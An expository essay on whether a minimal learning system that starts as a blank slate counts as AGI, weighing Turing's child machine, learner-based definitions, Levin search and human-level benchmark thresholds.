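# Whether a minimal learning system that starts as a blank slate already counts as AGI

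## The question and where it comes from

Researchers roughly agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial system whose intelligence extends beyond particular tasks. They disagree about what else a system needs to qualify. The most common answer is that it must match human performance on a broad range of tasks. A rival view emphasizes the ability to learn. On this view, a machine could start with no knowledge, do nothing useful for a long time, and still be an AGI, because it can learn to handle problems that nobody prepared it for. Much of the view's appeal comes from the comparison with human infants, who cannot do useful work but seem to have whatever makes human intelligence general.

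Two imagined systems illustrate the disagreement. The office system performs a thousand office tasks, from reconciling accounts to drafting contracts, as well as a competent employee does, but it cannot learn new ones. Even with a manual and a patient instructor, it would be no better at an additional task after a year. The learning system can do none of the thousand tasks on its first day and cannot even read. But it can learn to read, keep books, or play a card game that somebody invented that morning, if someone teaches it, without an engineer rewriting it between tasks.

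Which of the two systems is an AGI depends on the criterion. The human-level threshold requires a system to match human performance on a broad range of tasks. By that standard, the learning system fails, at least for now, and the office system seems to pass. The learner criterion reverses both verdicts. It requires only that a system be able to learn on unfamiliar problems, meaning problems that neither its designers nor its past experience specifically prepared it for.

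The swap holds only if the list of human tasks leaves out learning a new job. People do learn new jobs, and a list that included this would rule out the office system. Serious versions of the human-level threshold include learning. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), lists it among ten mental faculties in which an AGI should match people. Both camps can therefore deny that the office system is AGI. They still disagree about the learning system on its first day, and their dispute is over whether the ability to learn is enough by itself, before the system has learned anything.

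### Turing's child machine

The idea of building a machine that starts untrained and learns is about as old as the idea of building a thinking machine. The British mathematician Alan Turing described such an "unorganised machine" in *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory. The simplest kind, his A-type, was a network of randomly wired two-state units, all of which combined their inputs by the same elementary rule of logic. The network had no purpose to begin with. In the B-type, Turing added a small switching circuit to each connection, so that outside interference could open some paths, close others and gradually organise the network. He compared this interference to education and suggested that the cortex of a human infant is also an unorganised machine. The report describes training one unorganised machine with rewards and punishments until its organisation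 resembles that of the ACE, the general-purpose computer Turing had designed for the laboratory. Turing also remarks that human intelligence realises its potential only with suitable education, which could serve as a summary of the learner criterion.

Turing (1950) returned to the idea in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, which introduced the imitation game, now better known as the Turing test. An interrogator exchanges written messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Turing guessed that a machine would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage to play the game well. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he estimated that some sixty people working steadily for fifty years could fill that storage by hand if they discarded nothing, and he wanted a quicker method.

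Turing's shortcut was to imitate the process that produces an adult mind. He split that process into the initial state of the mind at birth, the education it receives, and its other experience. A programmer would then have to write only the initial state, and teaching would supply the rest. Turing compared a child's brain to a new notebook from the stationer's, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets." He qualified the comparison with "presumably" and offered no evidence from infants, but he hoped the mechanism would be small enough to program easily. He assumed, as a first approximation, that teaching the machine would take about as much work as bringing up a human child.

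Turing did not expect the first child machine to be a good one. The experimenter would build one, teach it, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this to evolution, with the machine's structure corresponding to heredity and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a remedy. He reported teaching one child machine "a few things", but by a method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. In a 1996 paper on Turing's anticipation of neural networks, Copeland and Proudfoot identify this machine as one of the unorganised machines of his 1948 report.

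Turing also saw that rewards and punishments convey little information. If a teacher has no other way to reach the pupil, the amount of information that gets through cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child learning a poem this way would have to guess at the text and take a blow for each wrong guess. The machine therefore needs another channel as well, such as one for receiving orders in a symbolic language. Building in that channel makes the machine less of a blank slate, and Turing left open how much more to build in. He wrote that one could keep the child machine as simple as possible, or give it a complete system of logical inference and fill much of its memory with definitions and propositions.

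Turing contributed a design to the learner criterion, the child machine, along with a guess about how little that design needs. In his paper, the child machine is a way to save labour in building an adult mind, and the imitation game remains the test throughout. He never writes that the machine would count as intelligent before its education. The Association for Psychological Science column *Children, Creativity, and the Real Key to Intelligence* presents the child machine as a second, harder test that Turing proposed alongside the imitation game and that most readers overlook. That seems a stretch as a reading of Turing, though the column makes a good point that children construct knowledge where adults often just use it.

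### The G in AGI

*Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang, 2007), an online introduction that Wang still updates, describes how mainstream AI research moved from general machines to special-purpose programs in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because the ambitious early projects had failed. By the turn of the century, a typical AI program did only one thing, such as playing poker or converting text to speech.

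The name AGI came out of impatience with this. In the podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (Google DeepMind, 2025), Legg says that Ben Goertzel, with whom he had worked, was planning a book about the old dream of machines that can do many different things and wanted a name for them. Legg suggested including the word "general". Burnell and colleagues date this to 2001 and add that Mark Gubrud had used the term in a 1997 paper, which Legg did not know about. The book came out in 2006 as *Artificial General Intelligence*, and by Wang's account a workshop that year drew around forty researchers. They began holding their own conferences in 2008.

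Legg meant "AGI" to name a field of study. Then people online began asking when AGI would arrive, which turned it into the name of a kind of machine and created the need for a definition. He now thinks it was perhaps a mistake not to have given one.

Early descriptions of AGI support both answers. Gubrud's AGI would "rival or surpass the human brain", which is a demanding, human-level threshold, but he also wanted it to acquire general knowledge. The book that Goertzel edited with Cassio Pennachin requires, in a single sentence, a reasonable degree of self-understanding, an ability to solve a variety of complex problems, and an ability to learn to solve problems that were unknown to the system when it was created. The last requirement is close to the learner criterion, but a blank-slate system starts without the first two. A 2007 text by Wang and Goertzel comes closest to a pure learner criterion.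 They wrote that an AGI does not have to solve every kind of problem, but that "it has the potential to solve any problem in any domain ...". *Essentials of general intelligence*, by the AI developer Peter Voss, likewise treats acquiring skills, rather than having them, as the mark of general intelligence.

Wang has since sorted the competing readings of "general" in AGI. Some people take a general system to be one that can solve every problem humans can solve. He calls this reading intuitive and widely accepted, though critics object that it measures everything by humans. Others take it to be one that can solve every problem a computer could solve in principle. The standard model of such a system, AIXI, is a mathematical ideal that no actual computer can run. Wang's own program, NARS, follows a more modest reading, in which a general system can *try* any problem it can represent. Only the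 first reading uses human performance as the standard. The history of the word doesn't settle what AGI means, since people can cite Gubrud to argue that it has always meant human-level AI, or Wang and Goertzel to argue that it has always meant learning.

### Learning, priors and potential

The argument depends on a few terms that people often use loosely. Burnell and colleagues define learning as acquiring new knowledge, skills or understanding through experience, study or instruction. A prior is whatever a learner brings to a problem before any experience of that problem, whether it was there from the start or picked up earlier. An Italian speaker has a large prior for learning Spanish, for example, and a newborn's tendency to look at faces is a small prior for dealing with people.

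In the loose sense, a blank slate is a starting state without knowledge of any particular domain. In the strict sense, it also has no built-in assumptions of any sort. The two senses are easy to confuse, and the distinction is important. Turing's notebook is blank only in the loose sense, because it comes with a little mechanism.

The pretrained model is at the other end. Its makers train it on a large body of data before anyone uses it, and its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, normally stay fixed afterwards. The language models behind chatbots are of this type. The Association for Psychological Science column explains that GPT-3, an early example, was trained by taking a few words of text and predicting the next few, over billions of cases. A pretrained model therefore starts work with an enormous prior, whereas a child learns from a few people, animals and objects.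 The model can use new information within a conversation, but lasting change is harder. In the December 2025 Google DeepMind interview, Legg listed continual learning (learning during use that lasts) among the weaknesses of systems at the time.

Another distinction is between actual ability, which is what a system can do now without further learning, and potential ability, which is what it could come to do after suitable experience or teaching. The office system has a lot of actual ability and no potential ability, while the learning system is the reverse. Potential ability has to come from the system's own learning. Otherwise every laptop would be an AGI, because an empty computer could come to do almost anything once a programmer had written the software for it. The line between teaching and reprogramming is not always obvious, though, and Turing thought that writing on the notebook's pages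 and adding mechanism to it were almost the same thing.

Raymond Cattell, a psychologist who worked on intelligence testing, drew a similar distinction in the 1940s when he proposed that general intelligence has two parts. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new problems where earlier learning gives little direct help, such as finding the rule in a grid of unfamiliar shapes. Crystallized intelligence is the use of what one has learned, such as vocabulary, arithmetic, or the standard way to do a job. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities includes both. *A Definition of AGI* bases its definition on that theory and requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

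The office system has only crystallized intelligence. The learning system is not quite a case of purely fluid intelligence, because a fluid-intelligence test measures an ability the person already has. The person taking it understands the instructions and has spent years looking at shapes, while a newborn would score zero. Anyone who argues that infants are generally intelligent because they have fluid intelligence still has to explain in what sense they have it.

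### "Baby" and "minimal"

The learning system is a minimal learner, where "minimal" means that it starts with little knowledge or skill, though it has a general ability to learn. Two similar phrases in current use mean something else, and both require a system to be able to do more on its first day.

A 2025 online forum post uses "baby AGI" to mean a system whose ability to solve novel problems falls well within the human range, even if below the average. The author complained that definitions of AGI had become so demanding that only geniuses could meet them. He or she thought baby AGI clearly existed already, and was unsure only whether the first was GPT-4 or one of the early models trained to reason at length before answering. These models are "babies" in the sense that they are early and modest examples of AGI, but they are not blank slates, because they were pretrained on a large share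 of what people have written. One reader objected that people who have spent years reading warnings about AGI will take the term to mean the powerful systems described in those warnings. The objection would apply at least as strongly to calling a minimal learning system an AGI on its first day.

Legg's "minimal AGI" sets an even higher standard. In the Google DeepMind interview he defined it as an artificial agent that can do at least "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". It is "minimal" because it is the lowest level on his scale. "Full AGI", which covers even the most exceptional human feats, comes next, followed by superintelligence. Legg had used a similar standard before. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, Marcus quotes an earlier wording that required better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks, and complains that it changed the standard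 he and Legg had discussed in public a year before.

Legg would test for minimal AGI in two stages. A system first faces a large collection of tasks for which typical human performance is known, and a single failure rules it out. If it passes, a team gets a few months, with full access to its internal workings, to find any ordinary cognitive task that it cannot do. The learning system would fail at the start of the first stage. The office system might get further, depending on the tasks in the collection, but it probably wouldn't pass the second stage. Legg expects that people will one day take for granted that they can make up a card game, teach a general system the rules, and play.

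## The argument from the child, step by step

Most of the support for the learner criterion comes from an argument about children:

1. A young child is generally intelligent.
2. A young child can do very little.
3. So general intelligence does not consist in what one can already do.
4. What the child has is the ability to learn on unfamiliar problems.
5. So an artificial system with that ability is an AGI.

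Steps 1, 2 and 4 are the premises. Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, because if a child who can do very little is generally intelligent, then general intelligence cannot require being able to do a lot. Anyone who wants to keep that requirement has to reject step 1 or step 2.

The remaining steps are less secure. Step 4 reasons that something other than present skill must make the child generally intelligent, and picks the ability to learn. That is the obvious candidate, but there are others. People may call a baby intelligent only because she belongs to a species whose adults are. Or her intelligence may lie in the particular equipment she is born with for dealing with faces, objects and speech, in which case "the ability to learn" leaves out too much. Step 5 then assumes that the ability to learn is sufficient for general intelligence. Perhaps every general intelligence can learn but some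 learners are not general intelligences, just as every car has an engine but some things with engines are not cars.

The word "child" is also ambiguous. The argument requires a single child who is generally intelligent but can do almost nothing. It would be odd to deny that a five-year-old is generally intelligent, but she can already hold conversations, make plans and tell lies. A newborn can do almost nothing, but it is much less obvious that she is generally intelligent. The argument therefore sounds best when the reader pictures an older child for step 1 and a younger one for step 2. A defender could answer that the five-year-old got her skills by using an ability she already had as a newborn. That may well be right, but it is roughly what step 4 claims, so the defender cannot use it to support the steps that lead to step 4.

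### Which step each opponent rejects

*A Definition of AGI* scores systems from 0% to 100%, where 100% matches a well-educated adult. A toddler would score far lower, so anyone who accepts the definition has to reject the claim that a young child is generally intelligent, at least as an all-or-nothing claim. The natural way to do this is to say that general intelligence comes in degrees and that the toddler has a little of it. Since she also has a few skills, general intelligence could still consist in skills.

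This is a good reply, but it has an awkward consequence. Imagine a program that does exactly what a particular one-year-old can do and will never do anything else. If only skills matter, the program and the child have the same amount of general intelligence. Most people would say that the child has more, and the obvious reason is that she can learn. The AI researcher François Chollet makes a related complaint about benchmarks, the standard tests for AI systems. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises it, they measure skill, which developers can increase with enough training data without giving the system any general ability to reason.

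*A Definition of AGI* gives some credit for learning, though. It scores long-term memory storage, which it describes as the capability to continually learn new information, and the program that stays one year old forever would lose marks there. So the disagreement is partly about step 4, and about whether learning is what matters or just one item on the list. Burnell and colleagues also treat learning as one item, which they divide into forming concepts, associating things that occur together, learning from rewards and punishments, learning by watching others, and several more. A system could be good at one of these and very bad at another, so "the ability to learn" may not be a single thing that a child has and a machine could copy.

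Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about advanced AI, disputes step 1 because he thinks that even adults are not fully general. He argues, in a remark quoted in Quintin Pope's *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, that fully general minds would be as good at programming as at throwing and running. Pope replies that evolution did not give humans specific cognitive capabilities. People's unequal skill at these tasks still suggests that the child's ability to learn is lopsided, and that some things come easily to her because her ancestors needed them. It doesn't show that people can't learn unfamiliar things, since people do learn to program and none of their distant ancestors did.

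Few people reject step 2. Rejecting it would require evidence from developmental psychology that infants know much more than they can show. Legg and others who want human-level performance would reject step 5 even if they accepted every step before it. Being able to learn what people can typically do is not enough for Legg's minimal AGI.

### How far the defenders go

The closest anyone comes to step 5 is a remark in *Baby AGI and Developmental Cognitive Science*, published on a personal website. The piece discusses AGI-21, the field's 2021 conference, where an important theme was bootstrapping, or getting a system to build up its abilities from a small start. The author concluded that researchers should aim first for a minimal system that could give rise to AGI. The author adds that one may argue that such a system is already general enough, and that one clearly exists, namely the human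 child.

No argument for this follows, and "give rise to" is too weak, because a fertilised egg gives rise to a general intelligence and nobody thinks the egg is one. The system would at least have to become generally intelligent by learning. A participant in an online discussion of AGI design included this requirement, writing that an AGI need not already have an interesting skill but must be able to acquire any such skill if it has suitable inputs, enough processing power and a goal that the skill would serve.

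Voss holds much the same view in *Essentials of general intelligence* (2002), where he equates general intelligence with the ability to learn anything, at least in principle. But his starting system has more built in than "minimal" suggests. It needs senses, a way to store what it learns, and a way to act on the world. It should also choose its own data, because if people select and format the data, some of the intelligence is theirs. Voss calls this starting point a seed, a limited but carefully chosen set of basic abilities that the builders then nurture to maturity. He also warns that generality makes a system less efficient. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, would not have become champion if its designers had also wanted it to learn language and direct air traffic. On this view, playing chess poorly is not evidence that a system lacks general intelligence.

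Wang (2019) gives the most careful version in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*. He defines intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources, meaning that the system has no ready procedure for a problem, or has one but lacks the resources to run it. Wang breaks this condition into three requirements. The system must have finite processing power. It must work in real time, where tasks can arrive at any moment and solutions lose value with delay. It must also be open, so that it can be given any task in a form it can take in.

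On this definition, the opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability, which is what the office system has. Wang's program NARS starts with "little innate problem-solving capability". He builds in its rules of inference and control routines, but its beliefs and skills come mostly from experience. Tests of skill work reasonably well for people, he explains, because humans have similar innate abilities. A person who solves more problems has therefore probably learned better, so an IQ test indirectly measures learning. This inference fails for computers, because a programmer can prepare a system for the test and leave it unable to learn anything else.

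Wang's standard is very permissive in one respect, because he counts the attempt to adapt as adaptation. A system that adjusts to its past experience is adapting even if the future turns out differently and the adjustment makes matters worse. In a reply to Wang in *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Matthew Crosby and Henry Shevlin suggest giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, partly because this fits how people talk about the intelligence of animals and human experts. The definition in Wang's book *A General Theory of Intelligence* is closer to what they want, since it refers to a system's ability to achieve its goals.

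Wang thinks that no working definition of AI, including his own, is the correct one, and that researchers should choose one that is close to ordinary usage, exact, simple and fruitful. If the same is true of AGI, step 5 recommends a way to use the term, and people who use it differently are not making a factual mistake.

Xu (2024), in *What is Meant by AGI?*, builds on Wang and takes as axioms that anything intelligent can learn and that its memory and processing speed are limited, in theory as well as in practice. Xu then defines general intelligence as the ability to adapt, with limited resources, to an open environment. An environment is open if the system knows only a small part of it, if it may change so much that old regularities no longer hold, and if nobody has limited which problems can come up.

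Xu concludes that a typical machine-learning system is intelligent while it is training but not afterwards, because it has stopped adapting. By this reasoning, the intelligence is in the training process, and people who use a pretrained model receive only the product of that process. Whether this conclusion holds for chatbots depends on whether using new information within a conversation counts as learning.

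However, Xu's first axiom does not imply step 5. The axiom is that whatever is intelligent can learn, but step 5 needs something like the converse, that whatever can learn is intelligent. His definition of AGI comes closer, but it also requires the system to satisfy "certain principles", which Xu deliberately leaves open. If these included planning or reasoning, a blank slate might not qualify.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes AGI in more everyday terms. He sees it as being about figuring out how to do something you don't already know how to do, rather than knowing how to do lots of things. His example of something AI could not yet do was to found a company and grow it, without human help, to a billion dollars in annual revenue. A critic objected that hardly any humans could do that either. Byrnes replied that he had meant to illustrate how much room for improvement remained,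 not to define AGI. Still, a toddler with a shape sorter and the founder of a giant company are both figuring something out, so anyone using this criterion has to specify how much figuring out is enough.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, says that "a human being is not an AGI" in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. This appears to contradict step 1, but he is using the term in a demanding sense, for an AI that can do everything, and no human can do that. He says people have a foundation of skills, lack a huge amount of knowledge, and rely on continual learning. He would like to build a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student who doesn't know very much and can go off and become a programmer or a doctor. Patel asked whether he meant a mind that can learn to do every job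 rather than one that already knows how, and Sutskever said yes.

So Sutskever accepts much of the argument but gives the result another name. He also has a reason to believe step 4. Evolution may have helped people a lot with vision and movement, but mathematics and programming are too recent for it to have done much to prepare people for them. People still learn these subjects well, so he suspects that human learning does not depend mainly on a complicated prior. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because new skills can draw on older abilities, as reading draws on vision. A fifteen-year-old is also far from a blank slate, and Sutskever never says that the system would be an AGI, or a superintelligence, without its equivalent of those fifteen years.

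### A program that can find anything

If the ability to learn on unfamiliar problems were enough for AGI, some very simple programs would seem to qualify. The best example is Levin search, or universal search, which the mathematician Leonid Levin introduced in a two-page paper. It applies to problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, such as completing a Sudoku or finding the factors of a large number. It has no built-in knowledge of Sudoku or factoring, and runs every possible program, checking the outputs until one passes.

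There are infinitely many possible programs, so they cannot all have the same amount of time. Marcus Hutter describes the solution in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*. A program that is L bits long gets a fraction 2^-L of the computing time, so each extra bit halves its share. With a suitable encoding, the shares add up to no more than the whole. If the right program has L bits and needs t steps, including the check, the search will therefore finish after roughly

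2^L × t steps.

According to *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017), Levin search is as fast as the fastest program for the problem, except for a factor of 2^L. Theorists consider this optimal in one respect, because the factor does not depend on the Sudoku's size. As the puzzles get larger, the search time grows no faster than the best program's running time.

The factor is enormous, though. The table shows how long the search would take on a machine that performs 10^18 steps a second, if the right program needed only one step.

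| Length of the shortest adequate program | Search time |
|---|---|
| 60 bits | about 1 second |
| 70 bits | about 20 minutes |
| 80 bits | about 2 weeks |
| 90 bits | about 40 years |
| 100 bits | about 40,000 years |

A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of text, and few useful programs are that short.

Levin search is also an almost completely blank slate. It has no knowledge of any domain and can be described in a few lines, yet with enough time it will find a solution to any checkable problem that has one. Voss's phrase about learning anything in principle fits it quite well, and so does his remark that only processing and storage capacity limit what a complete AGI can learn to do. If this sort of ability is enough for AGI, then Levin search has been an AGI since the 1970s.

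More sophisticated versions don't remove the difficulty. Hutter found an algorithm that replaces the factor 2^L with a factor of 5. It looks for mathematical proofs that a program does the required job within a certain time, and meanwhile runs the fastest program it has found. But in *The New AI*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber points out that the search for proofs adds an unknown delay, which may again be huge.

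### Four conditions on the learner

A defender of the learner criterion would reply that children don't solve problems by Levin search. Xu would deny that Levin search is intelligent at all. He rules out brute-force search, however well it solves problems, because it cannot learn. After solving one Sudoku, Levin search takes just as long to solve another that is equally hard. Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* classifies it as "nonincremental" for this reason. A child who has learned to count, by contrast, finds it easier to learn to add. This suggests a condition of accumulation, that a system must keep what it learns and build on it.

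But Levin search is easy to modify so that it learns. *The New AI* describes an adaptive version. Whenever it finds a program that works, it increases that program's share of the computing time and reduces the shares of the others. Suppose several successes raise a 100-bit program's share from 2^-100 to one in a thousand. The next time that program is the right one, the search will take about a thousand times the program's running time, instead of about 10^30 times. It still needs 40,000 years to find its first 100-bit program, however, so accumulation is not enough. The learner must also be efficient, meaning that it can learn with an amount of time, computation and experience that it could actually get.

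Legg and Hutter don't think efficiency belongs in a definition of intelligence. Wang quotes them as calling the addition of resource limits "either superfluous, or wrong" because people do not normally judge intelligence by the resources it uses. Wang answers that every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit, explicit or implicit, and that people don't regard trying every possibility as an intelligent way to solve a problem. He seems to be right, at least when the question is whether an actual machine is an AGI, since Legg and Hutter were describing an ideal without resource limits.

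A spam filter can be efficient, handle messages that nobody prepared it for, and improve by accumulating what it learns from users' corrections. But it will never learn to do anything except sort messages. A definition of AGI needs a condition of breadth to exclude it. Xu's open environment, where nobody can say in advance what kinds of problem will come up, is one way to state that condition. Breadth is also a difficulty for Levin search, which works only if a computer can check the answer, because much of what a child learns, such as how to comfort a friend, comes with no such check.

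The remaining case is the dog, which learns in many kinds of situation, often from a few examples, and remembers what it learns. An artificial system that learned as well as a dog would be impressive, but it would never learn to read, no matter how long anyone taught it. If a machine is supposed to be generally intelligent in the way a child is, its ability to learn must also have a high enough ceiling. Defenders of the learner criterion may disagree about this. Voss thinks that animals have general intelligence to a lesser degree, and he designed his prototype for roughly animal-level abilities, so he might well accept the artificial dog. Byrnes's example of the company suggests that he expects a good deal more.

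With all four conditions added, step 4 becomes the claim that a child can learn to solve many kinds of unfamiliar problems, from a realistic amount of experience, building on what she has already learned, and to a high level. An artificial system that can do the same would then be an AGI. This version excludes Levin search, the spam filter and the dog. It doesn't exclude the learning system on its first day, because none of the conditions concerns what a system can already do.

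### Whether the human yardstick comes back

Breadth and accumulation can be described without mentioning people, but "efficient enough" and "high enough" are harder to define because they need a standard. Writers who define AGI by learning tend to use human ability as that standard. According to the survey *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), Chollet requires an AGI to acquire new skills at least as well as a human, and the survey's own definition requires it to adapt at least as generally as a human scientist. This looks like a step backwards, since the learner criterion was an attempt to stop measuring machines against people.

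One response is to take the thresholds from the problems themselves. In Wang's real-time setting, a correct solution can become worthless if it arrives too late. A learner is then too slow if its solutions are regularly worthless by the time it finds them, however long a person would have taken. This rules out extreme cases, since forty thousand years is too slow for practically anything. It is less help with a system that needs ten lifetimes of lessons to learn to read, because whether that is too slow depends on who is waiting. It doesn't help with the ceiling at all, because there doesn't seem to be any level that learning must reach for its own sake, and a threshold chosen so that children pass and dogs fail is defined by reference to people.

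A defender could also stop drawing a line between AGI and other systems. Wang considers intelligence a matter of degree, and one system can be more intelligent than another by acquiring knowledge in more forms, reorganising it in more complicated ways, or adapting more efficiently. The survey similarly compares systems without reference to people, and counts one system as more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can and some more. This leaves many pairs unranked, since each system may be able to do something the other cannot. The problem with using degrees is that a minimal learner would be an AGI only to some extent, and the spam filter would also be one to a smaller extent.

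The human-level threshold compares what machines and people can do. It seems better to keep the comparison with people but use the learner criterion, with its four conditions, to compare how they learn. A machine and a child would get the same lessons, and the test would be whether the machine learned as much from them. A machine that knows nothing before the first lesson could already have the ability this test is meant to reveal. The argument began with a child, so it already relied on a comparison with people. The test is also consistent with step 3, which denies only that general intelligence consists in what one can already do.

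A proposal by the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, included in a collection of definitions in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), comes close to this. Nilsson wanted researchers to develop "general-purpose, educable systems" that can learn and be taught to do any of the thousands of jobs humans do. A newly built system would not need to be able to do any of these jobs. But Nilsson, like Turing, saw education as a way to reach the human level, and he didn't conclude that such a system would already be there. In a passage that Wang quotes, he proposes to measure progress toward that level by the fraction of jobs that machines can perform acceptably.

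*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no clear meaning, because there is no standard set of tasks, no agreed way to combine different abilities into one result, and no fixed budget of resources. The same objection applies to human-level learning. Whether a machine meets that standard depends heavily on whether it is compared with a toddler or with the survey's scientist, and on whether the comparison counts examples, hours or energy. For example, a machine might need a thousand times as many examples as a child but get through them in an afternoon.

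The ceiling also raises a problem of evidence. Nobody can see how far a particular toddler will get, but people are confident that she will learn to read because nearly all earlier toddlers who had lessons did. The first machine of a new design has no such predecessors, so even if it satisfied all four conditions, nobody could know that it did when it was first switched on.

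## Human-level performance as the threshold

A threshold based on what a system can do now is easier to apply to a new machine, because testers can give the machine some tasks and compare its results with people's. But somebody has to choose the tasks and the people, and the best-known definitions of AGI differ on which to use.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such systems would have to do better than people, not just match them, but they could still be hopeless at a large minority of jobs. The definition doesn't exclude physical work, so taken literally it covers roofing and nursing as well as accounting. The company has since become less specific. In *Our principles* (2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, repeats that OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, but doesn't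 define the term. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the new principles are increasingly about the present as well as the future.

*Levels of AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Morris and colleagues that Legg co-wrote, grades systems by percentiles of skilled adults. A system at the 50th percentile does a task as well as the median adult who has the relevant skill. In Portuguese translation, for example, it has to match a competent translator rather than the median adult, who can't translate Portuguese at all. A system that reached the 50th percentile on every task would translate, keep books and write software competently, and almost nobody can do all three.

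*A Definition of AGI* uses a well-educated adult as its standard. It divides intelligence into ten broad abilities and adapts the tests that psychologists use on people to measure them. Each ability is worth 10 points, and only a system that scores all 100 counts as an AGI. The table gives one example for each ability, with the scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
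|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a word problem about buying pens | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip through three cities with limited flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in order | 2 | 4 |
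| Long-term memory storage | Summarise a story from the day before | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Tell which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

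A third of GPT-5's 30-point gain over GPT-4 came from seeing and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero. Another 7 points came from on-the-spot reasoning. *A Definition of AGI* uses equal weights to emphasize breadth and acknowledges that other weights would be reasonable. In August 2026 the paper's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the totals don't measure newer systems.

Neither model got any points for long-term memory storage. The tasks include remembering the name of someone the system met yesterday and applying a formatting rule the user explained earlier in the week. A model can do something similar if the earlier conversation is still in the text it is working on or can be searched. The researchers don't count this. They call it a "capability contortion", in which a strength hides a weakness, and argue that it is expensive and fails when a task depends on weeks of accumulated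 experience. One online critic asked why the researchers let GPT-5 reason step by step in writing, which also uses a strength to make up for a weakness. The line is hard to draw, since a forgetful person with a good diary also has a workaround, even though the diary doesn't improve her memory.

The learning system would score about zero on its first day. Most of the tasks are questions or instructions in English, so it couldn't even earn the 10 points for memory storage, which ought to be its strength. Apart from storage, the item closest to learning is probably adaptation, a part of on-the-spot reasoning worth 1 point. The system has to work out a hidden sorting rule when told only whether each guess is right. GPT-5 scored zero on both storage and adaptation and still got more than half of the total points.

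### Which human?

People vary widely in age, schooling and culture, so it isn't obvious whose performance a machine should match. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, concluded that this variety makes a comprehensive, fine-grained measure of AGI practically impossible. They settled for a rougher goal from Nilsson and drew up a roadmap that follows human development from birth to adulthood, with infancy near the start and AGI at the end.

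Using a well-educated adult as the benchmark makes the threshold more specific, but it excludes many people. The sample questions in *A Definition of AGI* cover the Congress of Vienna and the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture. The paper acknowledges that its examples are specific to English and not culturally neutral. The researchers use "well-educated" to mean someone who has mastered all the areas they test, which a college degree doesn't guarantee. An intelligent adult who never went to school would fail much of the exam.

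Defenders of the definition can reply that it applies only to machines, so it doesn't imply that this adult lacks general intelligence. They can also say that a standard can be useful without being exact. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, points out that people did useful work with the concept of number before they had a precise definition of it. It probably makes little difference whether the reference person is a nurse or an engineer if a system performs far below both.

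This seems right about measurement. But if the unschooled adult is generally intelligent and fails the exam, then the exam tests for education as well as general intelligence, as supporters of the learner criterion have said all along. Anyone who would waive this standard for a person but apply it to a machine needs to explain why education matters in the machine's case.

### Human specialists

Another objection is that humans are not general either, so matching them is not enough. In *Human ≠ AGI*, Yampolskiy (2020) imagines a company that announces a human-level AI. A customer asks it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise a phone number, and it fails at both. The company explains that most people can't do these things, so its AI can't either.

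Yampolskiy therefore separates human-level AI from AGI. He calls an agent general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. Humans don't qualify, because there are tasks that no human could learn. Some of his examples are tasks that narrow programs could already do in 2020, such as recovering a password from the sound of typing or predicting from a photograph of the retina whether someone smokes. To show that a task is beyond people, he suggests estimating how fast an average person can process what it requires, then checking whether even a life of 120 years would be too short to learn it.

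His best example comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. Suppose somebody cut an infant's optic nerve and inserted a device that shuffled its roughly one million fibres into a random but fixed order. All the information would still reach the brain, and a learner without built-in assumptions could learn as well from the shuffled signals as from the original ones. LeCun is sure that the child would never see as well as other people, because the connections in the visual cortex are local and rely on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the picture. This is only a thought experiment, though a plausible one.

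Yampolskiy's definition is a version of the learner criterion with an extremely high bar. He says that an AGI could learn anything learnable, and concludes that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing. The bar may be so high that nothing ever meets it. He says that animals can't learn chess and that people can't learn to speak animal "languages". Under this definition, if two agents can each learn something the other cannot, neither is general, no matter how much else they can learn.

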